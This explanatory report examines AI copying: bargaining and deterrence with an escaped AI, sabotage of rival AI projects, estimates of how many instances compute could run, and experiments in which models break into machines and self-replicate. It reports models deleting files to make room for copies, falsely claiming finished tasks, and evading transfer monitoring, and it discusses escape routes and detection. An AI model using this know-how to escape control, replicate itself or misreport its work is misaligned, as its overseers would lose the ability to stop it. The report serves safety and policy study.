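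Training a model with rewards may not give it self-centred goals. A model rewarded for solving mathematics problems might develop the goal of having them solved, no matter who solves them, or it might develop no lasting goal about them. Even if its goal refers to "me", that word could cover all instances with the same weights, in which case copies would not be rivals.

If Salib's argument is right, bargaining would be easier, because a limit on processors would limit most of the AI's growth. But the argument covers only what the AI itself would choose. Salib expects people to keep building more capable models whether or not existing ones want them to, which would still shift the odds.

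### Cheap losses and missing limits

In this model, an AI's readiness to lose single copies narrows the range of possible deals but does not eliminate it. If fighting itself does the AI no harm, the lowest share it will accept in the first example rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and people would still give it up to 0.4. A disagreement of more than 0.1 about the odds is then enough to prevent a deal, where previously it took more than 0.2.

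An AI can't replace hardware by copying itself, so threats against processors may deter it even when threats against instances would not.

A war that has started can also stay limited or become total. Goldstein models this choice as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, each side does best by matching the other, and should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so.

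The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies find such limits without talking, by settling on lines both can recognise, such as a river, a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. Goldstein points out that many of these limits depend on each side having something similar to lose. People spare enemy civilians partly to protect their own, but there may be no AI civilians. Data centres may stand inside human cities, so an attack on the AI could kill the attackers' own people. Distance, which weakens human armies, may make little difference to an AI.

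Copying also removes the restraint that taking prisoners can place on an opponent. A captured instance is of little use as a hostage if thousands of others have the same weights. Even a captured weights file is a hostage only if it is the last copy, and the captor can't know whether it is.

Goldstein's remedies would make the two sides more alike. People could give AI systems a territory of their own, or keep military AI clearly separate from civilian AI. They could also publish a "price list", an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, that matches each human city with a computing cluster. The price list suggests that the two sides are already somewhat alike, because data centres, like cities, are fixed, valuable and hard to replace. Threats against data centres could therefore work like threats against cities, if both sides knew which ones the AI depended on. An AI that uses computers belonging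 to thousands of people without their knowledge has no such sites for humans to threaten or spare.

### Offering a copy for inspection

Copying might also help solve the commitment problem. An AI could give the other side a copy of its weights to examine, whereas a foreign leader can't provide a duplicate of their mind. Inspectors could then tempt the copy to break the deal, much as Shulman proposed testing emulations. Clifton expects that the ability of parties to verify one another's internal workings will change which commitments are credible. Salib similarly suggests that AI systems might show each other their code, or predict what an opponent will do if it is an exact copy of themselves.

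The inspection would not need to be perfect. In the two-round example, people get 1.3 by attacking. If the AI promises them 0.4 in the second round, they get 1.4 in total if it keeps the promise and 1.2 if it does not, so peace is better for them if they think the AI is more than 50% likely to keep its word. A test that raised their confidence from 20% to 60% would prevent the war, even though they would still see a 40% chance of betrayal.

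But the copy may recognise the test, and the AI may have trained an honest version specially for the inspectors. The inspectors can guard against that substitution by checking that the file on each server they can reach matches the one they tested, but they can't check servers they don't know about. The check also doesn't cover the instructions and notes on the server.

Handing over the weights also puts the AI at risk. Inspectors can search the copy for weaknesses that every other instance shares, as Bostrom and Shulman warned. An AI that expects people to use those weaknesses to attack it later has reason to refuse, even if it intends to keep its promise.

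Transparency can also make threats more credible. Clifton illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, but only if the other driver sees it. If an AI can prove that its copies will keep a promise, it can also prove that they will retaliate whenever anyone deletes one of them. Clifton therefore leaves open when mutual transparency makes such commitments more dangerous and when it makes them less dangerous.

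### Which copies does a promise bind?

When an instance of an AI makes a promise, it is less clear who has to keep it than when a person signs a contract. The instance that made the promise may end within the hour, and others with the same weights may never learn of it.

Whether a promise carries over to a model's copies depends on where it is stored. If training has made the model reliably keep a certain agreement, every exact copy has the same tendency, including copies that nobody has found. If the agreement is only in an instance's notes, it affects only the instances that read those notes. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain a copy, which may remove the tendency. Inspecting one copy therefore gives good evidence about identical copies in similar circumstances, but weaker evidence about other copies.

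People could respond by holding every copy responsible for what any copy does. For example, they might let an AI keep its data centres only while no copy attacked a computer network. This would give the other copies a reason to find and stop rogue ones. But it would let a single defector, or a person running a stolen copy, break the agreement. Governments that negotiate with rebel movements face the same difficulty when one faction rejects a ceasefire.

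Promises that people make to AI systems have a similar weakness. A new instance has no memory of how people treated earlier ones, and its user controls most of what it can see. So people could keep a promise for years and still be unable to convince an instance that they had.

### Threatening a rival's AI project

A government might threaten to sabotage a rival's AI instead of relying on promises. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They expect major powers to threaten any project that might give one of them lasting dominance, and think this shared vulnerability could discourage such projects without a war. The threats escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres and wider hostilities.

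Copying is central to this danger. Hendrycks's example of a line that no country should cross is running thousands of AIs that do AI research without people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of more advanced AI, objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this line comes very late and is hard to monitor. A country could approach it in small steps, and a fleet of AI programmers is already close to being one of AI researchers. If the same model can do both jobs, a country might be able to switch the fleet to research without adding any hardware that a spy could notice.

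Stored copies also limit what sabotage can do. Developers save versions of a model during training and track its performance closely. MIRI argues that if someone corrupts a training run, developers can go back to the last good version and lose only the progress since then. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney add that a country can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move training elsewhere. They think this makes MAIM much weaker than nuclear deterrence, where a retaliatory strike is almost certain to succeed.

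The effect of a strike depends on whether the model is finished. During training, losing a data centre can cause delays even if every saved version of the model survives. Once the model is trained, a strike reduces the number of instances that can run. A country that runs a million instances in ten equal data centres and loses eight of them can still run 200,000, and more as it replaces the hardware.

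In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project completely. A rival would have to spend heavily to protect its data centres, leaving less for research, and its response to smaller attacks would reveal its intentions. They also argue that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, and that the supply chain for advanced processors is fragile enough for a major power to block for months or years.

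The two-round example supports part of this reply. Sabotage that keeps a rival's later chance of victory at 0.6 instead of 0.7 removes the reason for preventive war, even though the rival keeps its weights. Delay is worth less if the rival can catch up before the next negotiation, so the sabotage may have to continue. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the viability of repeated sabotage as an open question.

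Governments can also narrow a gap with a rival by copying its model. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay argues that stealing weights is a kind of maiming attack, because it reduces the rival's lead. The theft destroys nothing, and the victim may not notice it. But the thief still needs hardware, and in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage expects that a lack of computing power for adapting and running AI systems will be the main thing holding back countries behind the United States.

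Theft makes the right level of security hard to choose. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, deterrence by sabotage largely requires projects to be secure enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, but open enough for rival governments to observe and sabotage. If criminals steal the weights, threatening the original developer's data centres does not threaten their copies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if security becomes too good, governments would have only missile strikes left to threaten, which would be dangerously unstable.

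The threat of those strikes may not be credible either. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader might prefer some risk of American dominance to the risk of a nuclear response. In the same volume as Brundage, Fearon doubts that AI would bring such dominance, because a country with nuclear weapons could protect them with decoys, random movements and disconnected computers. If Fearon is right, the shift in power is smaller than MAIM assumes. But Mueller's chapter stresses that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly feared an unstoppable rival might still attack.

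Some analysts would rather make AI projects harder to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a more resilient AI ecosystem to deter attacks, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) recommends mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Spare copies of weights provide some of this resilience cheaply. A country that knows it can recover from a first strike has less reason to panic, and its rival has less to gain from attacking. But spare copies and dispersed data centres would also make it harder for anyone, including their owner, to stop an AI that had escaped control.

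MIRI would aim the threats at an earlier stage, the manufacture of advanced processors or their concentration in data centres. MIRI accepts that this would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI. But the threats would target something an opponent can't copy, before there is a finished model to store.

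## Estimates of how many copies the available computers could run

The supply of processors limits how many instances of an AI can run at once, because processors can't be copied the way software can. Published estimates of that number range from hundreds of thousands to billions. They disagree less than this range suggests, because they measure different things. Some cover one company's machines and others the whole world's, and some count sessions while others count the people whose work those sessions could match.

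### Karnofsky's 300 million copies

Training a model takes far more computing power than running one instance of it, so the machines that trained it can then run many instances. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, estimates how many. Its figures are adapted from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computing power needed for human-level AI partly from comparisons with the brain. It assumes that training would take 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one instance would take 10^14 operations per second. Dividing the two gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The computing power used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each.

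That many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. Karnofsky wanted to show that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity by numbers alone. A workforce of that size could earn money to buy or rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the hardware it had. He thought this could quickly produce billions of copies.

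Karnofsky's inputs are now mainly of historical interest. He was imagining an AI built around 2036, and neither number came from a working system. The philosopher Toby Ord reports in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that xAI spent about 10^26 operations on refining its Grok 4 model after pre-training, one ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure of 10^30. Running a model also takes less computation than he assumed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token. At ten tokens a second, that is 1 to 6 trillion operations a second, compared with Karnofsky's 100 trillion.

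### The same sum for a language model

Let N be the number of weights a model uses for each token, and D the number of tokens in its training data. Running the model on one token takes about 2N operations, because the machine multiplies by each weight and adds the result to a total. Training on one token takes about 6N operations, of which 2N are used to make a prediction and 4N to work out how each weight should change. Training on all the data therefore takes about 6ND operations. The same number of operations spent running the model would produce about 6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens.

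The compute used to train a model on 20 trillion tokens could generate three times as many tokens, or 60 trillion. An instance producing ten tokens a second would generate about 316 million in a year, so that compute could supply about 190,000 copy-years (a copy-year is one instance working without pause for a year). For Kimi K2, which was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, the figure is about 147,000. The model's size doesn't affect these estimates, because a bigger model needs proportionally more compute both to train and to run.

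This is roughly 1,700 times smaller than Karnofsky's answer entirely because it assumes less training per weight. At ten tokens a second, 10^14 operations a second is enough to run a model that uses 5 trillion weights for each token. Spending 10^30 operations on training that model would mean giving it about 33 quadrillion tokens, 1,700 times as many as 20 trillion. If human-level AI needs much more training for its size than today's models get, the true figure will be closer to Karnofsky's.

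The number of copies running at once depends on how quickly the owner uses the copy-years. If training took three months, the same machines could run 760,000 copies for the next three months.

Reinforcement learning, in which developers have a model attempt tasks and reward its successes, is one of several features of recent AI systems that change the result. It increases the computing power needed for training but not for each token afterwards. Ord reports that xAI used roughly as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training, which would double the number of copy-years.

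If long reasoning makes a model produce 100 times as many tokens per task, each copy finishes a hundredth as many tasks in the same time. Operators also use processors less efficiently when serving a model than when training one. Training commonly achieves 30% to 50% of a processor's theoretical speed, while Epoch AI assumes 5% to 30% for serving.

Each row below changes one thing from the first:

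| Assumption | Copy-years from the training compute |
|---|---|
| 20 trillion training tokens, ten tokens a second | 190,000 |
| Reinforcement learning doubles the training compute | 380,000 |
| Serving uses the processors a quarter as efficiently as training | 48,000 |
| Each task takes 100 times as many tokens | Work worth 1,900 of the original copy-years |

The 3D rule still holds for sparse models such as Kimi K3, because N counts only the weights the model uses for each token.

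However, the rule leaves out the computing resources needed to read text. Downing (2026, *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*) reports that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and humans for 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Agents were mostly rereading text. A server can save the results of earlier reading to avoid repeating the calculation, but the saved results take up memory.

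### Memory, bandwidth and power

Memory often limits the number of copies before arithmetic capacity does. A model with 1 TB of weights needs at least thirteen processors with 80 GB of memory each, and using thirteen leaves only 40 GB for all the sessions to share.

Long sessions greatly reduce the number of copies a server can run. On a server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 processors, which have 288 GB each, the weights of Kimi K3 would leave about 80 GB free per processor. That is enough for around 250 sessions of 10,000 tokens but only about five sessions of a million tokens, which agents with long histories may need.

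Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a processor can read its memory, is another limit. To produce a token, a processor has to read the model's weights and do the arithmetic, and Epoch AI models the time needed as the longer of the two. Suppose a model has 100 billion one-byte weights, all used for every token, and runs on a processor that can read 8 TB and do 4,000 trillion operations per second, roughly like NVIDIA's B200. Reading the weights takes 12.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.05 milliseconds. With a single session, the processor would spend more than 99% of its time waiting for data.

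This processor can serve many sessions with one reading of the weights, so it could handle up to 250 at 80 tokens a second each. The number falls as sessions get longer, because the processor has to read each session's own memory separately. Someone running a few copies on a hidden machine pays far more per copy than a company that keeps its servers full, because fewer copies share each reading of the weights.

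Large numbers of copies are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. If an eight-processor server draws 15 kilowatts, including cooling, and runs 64 sessions, as in AMD's sample configuration for Kimi K3, each session takes about 230 watts. A thousand sessions would need 16 servers and about as much power as a large commercial building. A million would need over 230 megawatts, the output of a small power station.

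Getting more processors takes time. Epoch AI explains that a leading AI chip needs advanced logic circuits, high-bandwidth memory and special packaging to join them. Four chip designers (NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90% of the world's supply of that memory and packaging by value in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons growth in AI computing might slow.

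### Processors that already have work to do

Most existing processors are already in use. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million NVIDIA H100 processors, with 44% of it running models and the rest going to training and experiments. OpenAI could have more than doubled the number of copies it ran by stopping its research and using that computing power to run models. It would have had to turn away customers to use the 44% for its own purposes.

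An escaped AI starts with no processors, so it has to rent them unless it takes over other people's machines. The two high-end processors in Air and colleagues' example together cost $5 to $8 an hour, so eight would cost $20 to $32. At that price, $1 million a month would rent between 43 and 68 eight-processor servers. With 64 sessions on each, the AI could run roughly 2,700 to 4,400 instances. To run a million, it would need more than $200 million a month and hosting companies able to supply 15,000 servers.

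Countries also differ in how many copies they could run. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. If both countries had the same model and used all of this hardware to run it, the United States could run about seven times as many instances. Stealing the model would not close that gap. These figures count processors by location, but a company in one country may own or rent processors in another.

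### Recent estimates

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a widely quoted estimate in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He writes that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run "millions of instances" of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He says this matches the cluster sizes expected by about 2027. He also asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses, as an illustration rather than a count.

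The 3D rule gives 760,000 copies for the three months after training, or 1.5 million if reinforcement learning doubled the training compute. It assumes ten tokens a second, which is close to the speed of human thought but about ten times as fast as most people type. This estimate roughly agrees with the low end of Amodei's range if by "human speed" he means typing speed, but if he means the speed of thought, his instances would do at least ten times as much work as the rule allows.

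AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. The copies would need 6% of the company's computing power, mostly on chips designed for inference.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy on the machines it already used for running models. From OpenAI's hardware and ChatGPT's traffic, it estimated that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so that output would match the work of about 80 million people. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. At that rate, the same output would match the work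 of only 2.4 to 24 million people.

Epoch AI combined the two methods to get a middle estimate of 7 million, with a 90% chance that the true number lies between 400,000 and 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the brain's would have given only about 100,000. These figures apply only to tasks the model could already do.

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) give a newer estimate for the whole world. They project how much high-bandwidth memory manufacturers will ship from 2025 through 2027, because its supply limits how many AI chips can be made. They then convert that amount of memory into a number of processors and multiply by the number of sessions each can run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million simultaneous sessions of leading models.

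The number of copies depends heavily on the model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that the available computers could run 30 to 60 million sessions of Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable models, or 1.9 billion of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs much less computing power per session. In a conflict, the side with the most hardware would have to choose between running fewer of its best agents and running far more weaker ones.

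A session that never stops works 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a full-time employee. On that basis, Li and Bye equate the leading-model sessions with 140 to 700 million employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The comparison doesn't account for the quality of the work. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports a November 2026 test in which six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from the institute's work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

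The worldwide figure also assumes that every chip runs agents, but delays in building data centres could leave some chips unused. Customers also might not want that many agents. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold every year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. A surplus of chips would make it easier to start many extra copies at short notice, since nobody would have to interrupt other work.

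All these estimates go out of date quickly. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that total capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. The capacity to run agents may be growing faster. A November 2026 analysis on Epoch AI's list found that it grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year while computing power grew by a factor of 2.6, so counting processors alone would have missed much of the growth.

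In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller estimates the number of digital minds, which he defines by traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn. He expects that there could be hundreds of millions of them by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though his 95% range spans several orders of magnitude. He thinks computing power is unlikely to be the main limit, and that the total will depend more on how many AI companions, assistants and game characters people want.

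Shiller counts each character that users interact with as a separate mind. If one model on one cluster played a hundred virtual friends, he would count a hundred minds. That may be the wrong unit for assessing the balance of power, because whoever controls the cluster can change or stop all hundred at once.

### Fewer copies if each one thinks for longer

Ord argues that there may be far fewer copies of the first human-level AI than these estimates suggest. He considers a future in which companies improve their AI mainly by letting it think for longer, while the underlying model changes little. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same processors can run only a hundredth as many copies, or the same number at a hundredth of the speed.

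Karnofsky described a feedback loop in which the owner of an AI system that costs less than a human worker uses the profits to pay for more copies. Heavy inference might weaken this loop by making human-level AI more expensive, at first, than the people it could replace. Governments and researchers would then have some time to study such AI before it spread through the economy.

Stolen weights would be worth less if models needed a lot of inference, since the thief would still have to pay for it. But Ord points out that this protects only against people who need a model to do a lot of work. Someone who wants help with a few steps towards a biological weapon could pay for long reasoning on those steps alone, so more models would be capable enough to be dangerous. Unlike a large training run, inference doesn't need one enormous data centre, so an owner could make the copies harder to destroy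 by spreading them over many smaller sites.

Falling prices limit how long the shortage of copies could last. Stewart reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter over the past three years, or roughly 13-fold a year. If that continued, it would cancel out a hundredfold increase in cost in less than two years. Companies can also have a model work through problems at length, then train the next model to reach the same answers more directly. Ord's argument is therefore strongest for the months just after a new level of ability appears, when only a few organisations have it.

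### When more copies stop helping

In September 2026, OpenAI showed that a company can quickly assemble a large number of agents. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a computer-checkable proof, produced by an internal system, that the equations of fluid motion can break down. The company says this question had been unresolved for roughly 90 years. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), 10,000 agents produced the proof in 88 hours.

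If all 10,000 agents worked the whole time, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, or about 100 copy-years. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to work that long. The total is still only about 1/1,900 of what the 3D rule gives for a model trained on 20 trillion tokens. No employer could hire 10,000 mathematicians for four days and then let them go. But the total isn't enough to determine how much the last 9,000 agents contributed, or whether 1,000 would have found the proof in a week.

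More workers help less when some steps have to follow others. Suppose 1% of a job consists of steps that each depend on the one before, and copies can divide the other 99% equally. With n copies, the job takes 0.01 + 0.99/n of the time that one copy would need. This relationship, known as Amdahl's law, gives the following gains in speed:

| Copies | 0.1% of the work in sequence | 1% in sequence | 10% in sequence |
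|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 times faster | 50 times | 9.2 times |
| 10,000 | 909 times | 99 times | 10 times |
| 1,000,000 | 999 times | 100 times | 10 times |

If 1% of the work has to be done in sequence, going from 10,000 copies to a million barely speeds it up. Running each copy faster does help, because it shortens the sequential part too. Anyone comparing two AI workforces therefore needs to know the speed of the copies as well as their number.

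Copies can also attempt the same problem separately, which helps more when their attempts differ more. If each copy independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a solution, at least one of 10,000 copies will almost certainly find it. But if a shared flaw keeps every copy from trying the right approach, even a million copies will fail.

In AI research, extra copies use processors that could otherwise run experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that experiments already limit the pace of this research. It concludes that if an AI researcher's ideas are no better than those of the best people, a company should run no copies of it and save the processors for experiments. That seems too strong, because copies could also write code or find ways to run the same experiments with less computing. Competition for processors also matters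 much less in mathematics or hacking, where an agent can often test an idea with little computing. Where work depends on laboratories, factories or other people, agents have to wait for them. Amodei makes the same reservation about the fast instances he describes.

An escaped AI with $1 million a month could run a few thousand instances, while the company it escaped from might be able to use hundreds of thousands of instances of the same model to search for it. But Karnofsky argued that the company's copies add to the danger if AI systems in general have different goals from people and are willing to cooperate with one another.

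## Experiments in which AI systems copy themselves

An escaped AI could reach large numbers only if it could set up working copies of itself on other machines without human help, which researchers call self-replication. Experiments can test whether an AI is able to do this (its capability) or whether it tries to without being told (its propensity). Capability is easier to test, because researchers can tell a model to copy itself and see whether it succeeds. A test of propensity has to leave out that instruction, so the result depends heavily on the situation the researchers invent.

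### Copying to a machine that researchers supplied

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 open-weight models from developers such as Alibaba, Meta and Mistral AI. The researchers gave each model a harness and told it to make a running copy of itself on a second machine. A copy counted only if it had its own weights and harness, answered a greeting, and could keep running without the original. They left out closed models such as OpenAI's o1, whose weights an agent can't copy.

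Each of the 32 models had ten tries at copying itself, and 11 succeeded at least once. One of those 11 had about 14 billion weights, few enough to run on an ordinary personal computer. Two of the best, from Mistral AI and Alibaba, each succeeded seven times out of ten. With so few tries, the true rate for either could be from about 40% to 90%. Models that scored higher on a general test of ability also tended to copy themselves more reliably, with a correlation of about 0.69.

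OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently reported that their own models, which ranked higher on public tests, could complete only a few of the steps. Pan and colleagues think the companies failed to get the most out of their models, perhaps because of the harness. But Pan and colleagues also made the task fairly easy. They gave the agents the login details for the second machine, which was a virtual machine on the same physical server and already had suitable processors and basic software. The agents had to find out what was missing, move the files and start everything correctly, much as a system administrator would. They didn't have to break in, pay for anything or avoid being noticed.

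The researchers then repeated the task with one of the more capable models, Qwen2.5-72B, after removing software it needed from the second machine or leaving too little disk space there. The model still found ways to copy itself, including shutting down other programs and deleting existing files. An AI that did this to strangers' computers could cause a lot of damage, though the owners would also be more likely to notice.

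### Testing each skill separately

An escaped AI would have to do more than copy files to a prepared machine. *RepliBench*, a set of tests that the British government's AI Security Institute published in 2025, covers four abilities it would need: obtaining its own weights, getting money or computing power, installing itself on new machines, and keeping its access to them while people tried to regain control. The Institute divided these abilities into 20 groups of tasks and scored each group separately, using simulated banks, cloud companies and other services where possible.

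The best of the seven models tested scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task groups, but on the hardest versions it did so for only 9. A task counts as solved if at least one of ten attempts works. A model that succeeds on 7% of attempts would therefore score about 52%, since the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.93^10, or about 48%. An escaped AI that could retry unnoticed might do well under those conditions. If one failed attempt would alert a company's security staff, the success rate per attempt is more relevant.

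The models were good at renting servers and sending cryptocurrency, and some persuaded simulated people to give them money. They all failed a simple identity check like those banks use, and they had trouble with realistic protections around model weights. The Institute expected better image generation to help later models pass the identity check.

Scores have risen quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) tracks results on 11 of the 20 groups of tasks. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. They remained weakest at installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access.

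An AI that scores 60% on separate tasks has less than a 60% chance of escaping, because it would have to pass every stage. If there were four independent stages and it had a 60% chance at each, it would pass all of them only 13% of the time. The real stages are also harder than the simplified tests, and the AI would have to complete them without being detected. The AI Security Institute therefore doesn't treat success on RepliBench as proof that a model can replicate, though it does treat failure as evidence that the model can't.

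Some models also claimed to have finished tasks they had never started, or refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated. Their scores may therefore understate what they could do.

### Breaking in and copying in one run

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade Research tested two of these abilities together. They told AI agents to break into another computer, install a complete AI system there and check that it worked. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

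Sometimes a model refused the task. The researchers' main figures leave out those runs, which makes a large difference for some models:

| Model | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Working copies, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
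| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

For the open-weight Qwen models, the higher figures better indicate what a criminal could do, because anyone with the weights can train the models not to refuse. Refusals give more protection in closed models, but they were unreliable there too and depended on how the researchers described the task.

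Successive Claude models improved mainly at the steps after breaking into the target. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies, because it usually failed to move the weights. Opus 4.5 moved them much more often, but the copy it installed rarely responded. Opus 4.6 usually produced a working copy. Models have therefore become much better at installing and repairing AI software. Developers are unlikely to stop improving this skill, because it is also useful for ordinary work.

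The researchers gave Claude and GPT the files of Qwen3.5-122B to install instead of their own, because Claude's and GPT's weights stay on their owners' servers. The 81% figure therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can install another company's model. The resulting copy would have Qwen's abilities, and Qwen completed the same task only 19% of the time. To copy itself, Opus 4.6 would first have to steal its own weights from Anthropic.

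The Qwen models copied their own weights, and some of their copies made further copies. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. The researchers started each later stage from a copy that had already worked. If the three stages are independent, a chain with one try at each has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing them all. The targets differed, so the falling rates don't necessarily mean that the copies were getting worse.

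The smaller Qwen3.6-27B completed a chain of three copies on rented machines, going from Canada to the United States, then Finland, then India. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. The last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment. This shows that a small open-weight model can spread from machine to machine, but one chain is little evidence of how often it would succeed.

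### How far the result applies outside the laboratory

The researchers had built the targets to be easy to attack. Each had one simple flaw and none of the monitoring or other defences that a company normally uses. Each also held login details that real websites rarely expose. The agents knew which address to attack, and the machine there always had enough memory and suitable processors. Few computers reachable from the internet have such processors, and Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable ones would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

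Outside experts have similar doubts. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence describes the experiment as a series of fairly standard hacking steps. He thinks moving a full model is far more demanding than moving an ordinary computer worm (a program that spreads between machines by itself), and he worries more about criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar attacks. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School calls the system "a worm with a planner attached", though he considers the rapid improvement new. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, another security expert says malware has been copying itself for decades, but knows of no case outside a laboratory in which it has used a language model running on the infected machine.

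Defenders have a chance to notice the copying because a monitored company network should register a transfer of such large files. But companies that work with AI move such files routinely, and Air and colleagues found that the agents used several methods to transfer them. In some runs, without anyone suggesting it, an agent downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from the original machine. Defenders who watched only for outgoing transfers from infected machines would miss those copies.

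Defenders may also be too slow. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder. But that figure comes from ordinary intrusions, and an AI running at full power on someone else's expensive processors may be easier to notice than a person quietly reading files.

As models improved on these tests, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the results less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic's policy once listed self-replication as a reason to require stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version leaves it out of the criteria for those safeguards. OpenAI moved self-replication to a research category, where it no longer affects whether the company can release a model.

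### Smaller models and cheaper machines

The shortage of suitable processors matters less if smaller models can do the work. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 467*, Clark (2026) describes a prototype worm from the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and other institutions. The worm runs its AI model on the processors of the machines it infects, so it doesn't need its own server, and it uses the model to work out how to infect more machines.

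In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied whether an AI could spread across household devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. In their tests, a model with 9 billion weights got an AI model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the separate steps, but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order. GLM-5.2, a more capable model, could complete the whole process in a simplified test. Zhou and Freeman expected that if small models kept improving at their past rate, they would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

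Copies on household devices would spread slowly, taking days to double in number, but there would be no data centre to switch off. Unlike ordinary malware, an AI could also work out how to use a device it had never encountered before.

Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed some security steps from its tests. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports a more serious objection to an experiment in which the researchers ran a small model across 15 television boxes. Critics say that the model directing the work ran somewhere else. If so, the experiments show that cheap devices can run a small model and that a larger model can organise the copying, but not that a small model can run on devices it has taken over and organise the copying from there, which it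 would have to do to spread by itself.

### Do models try without being told to?

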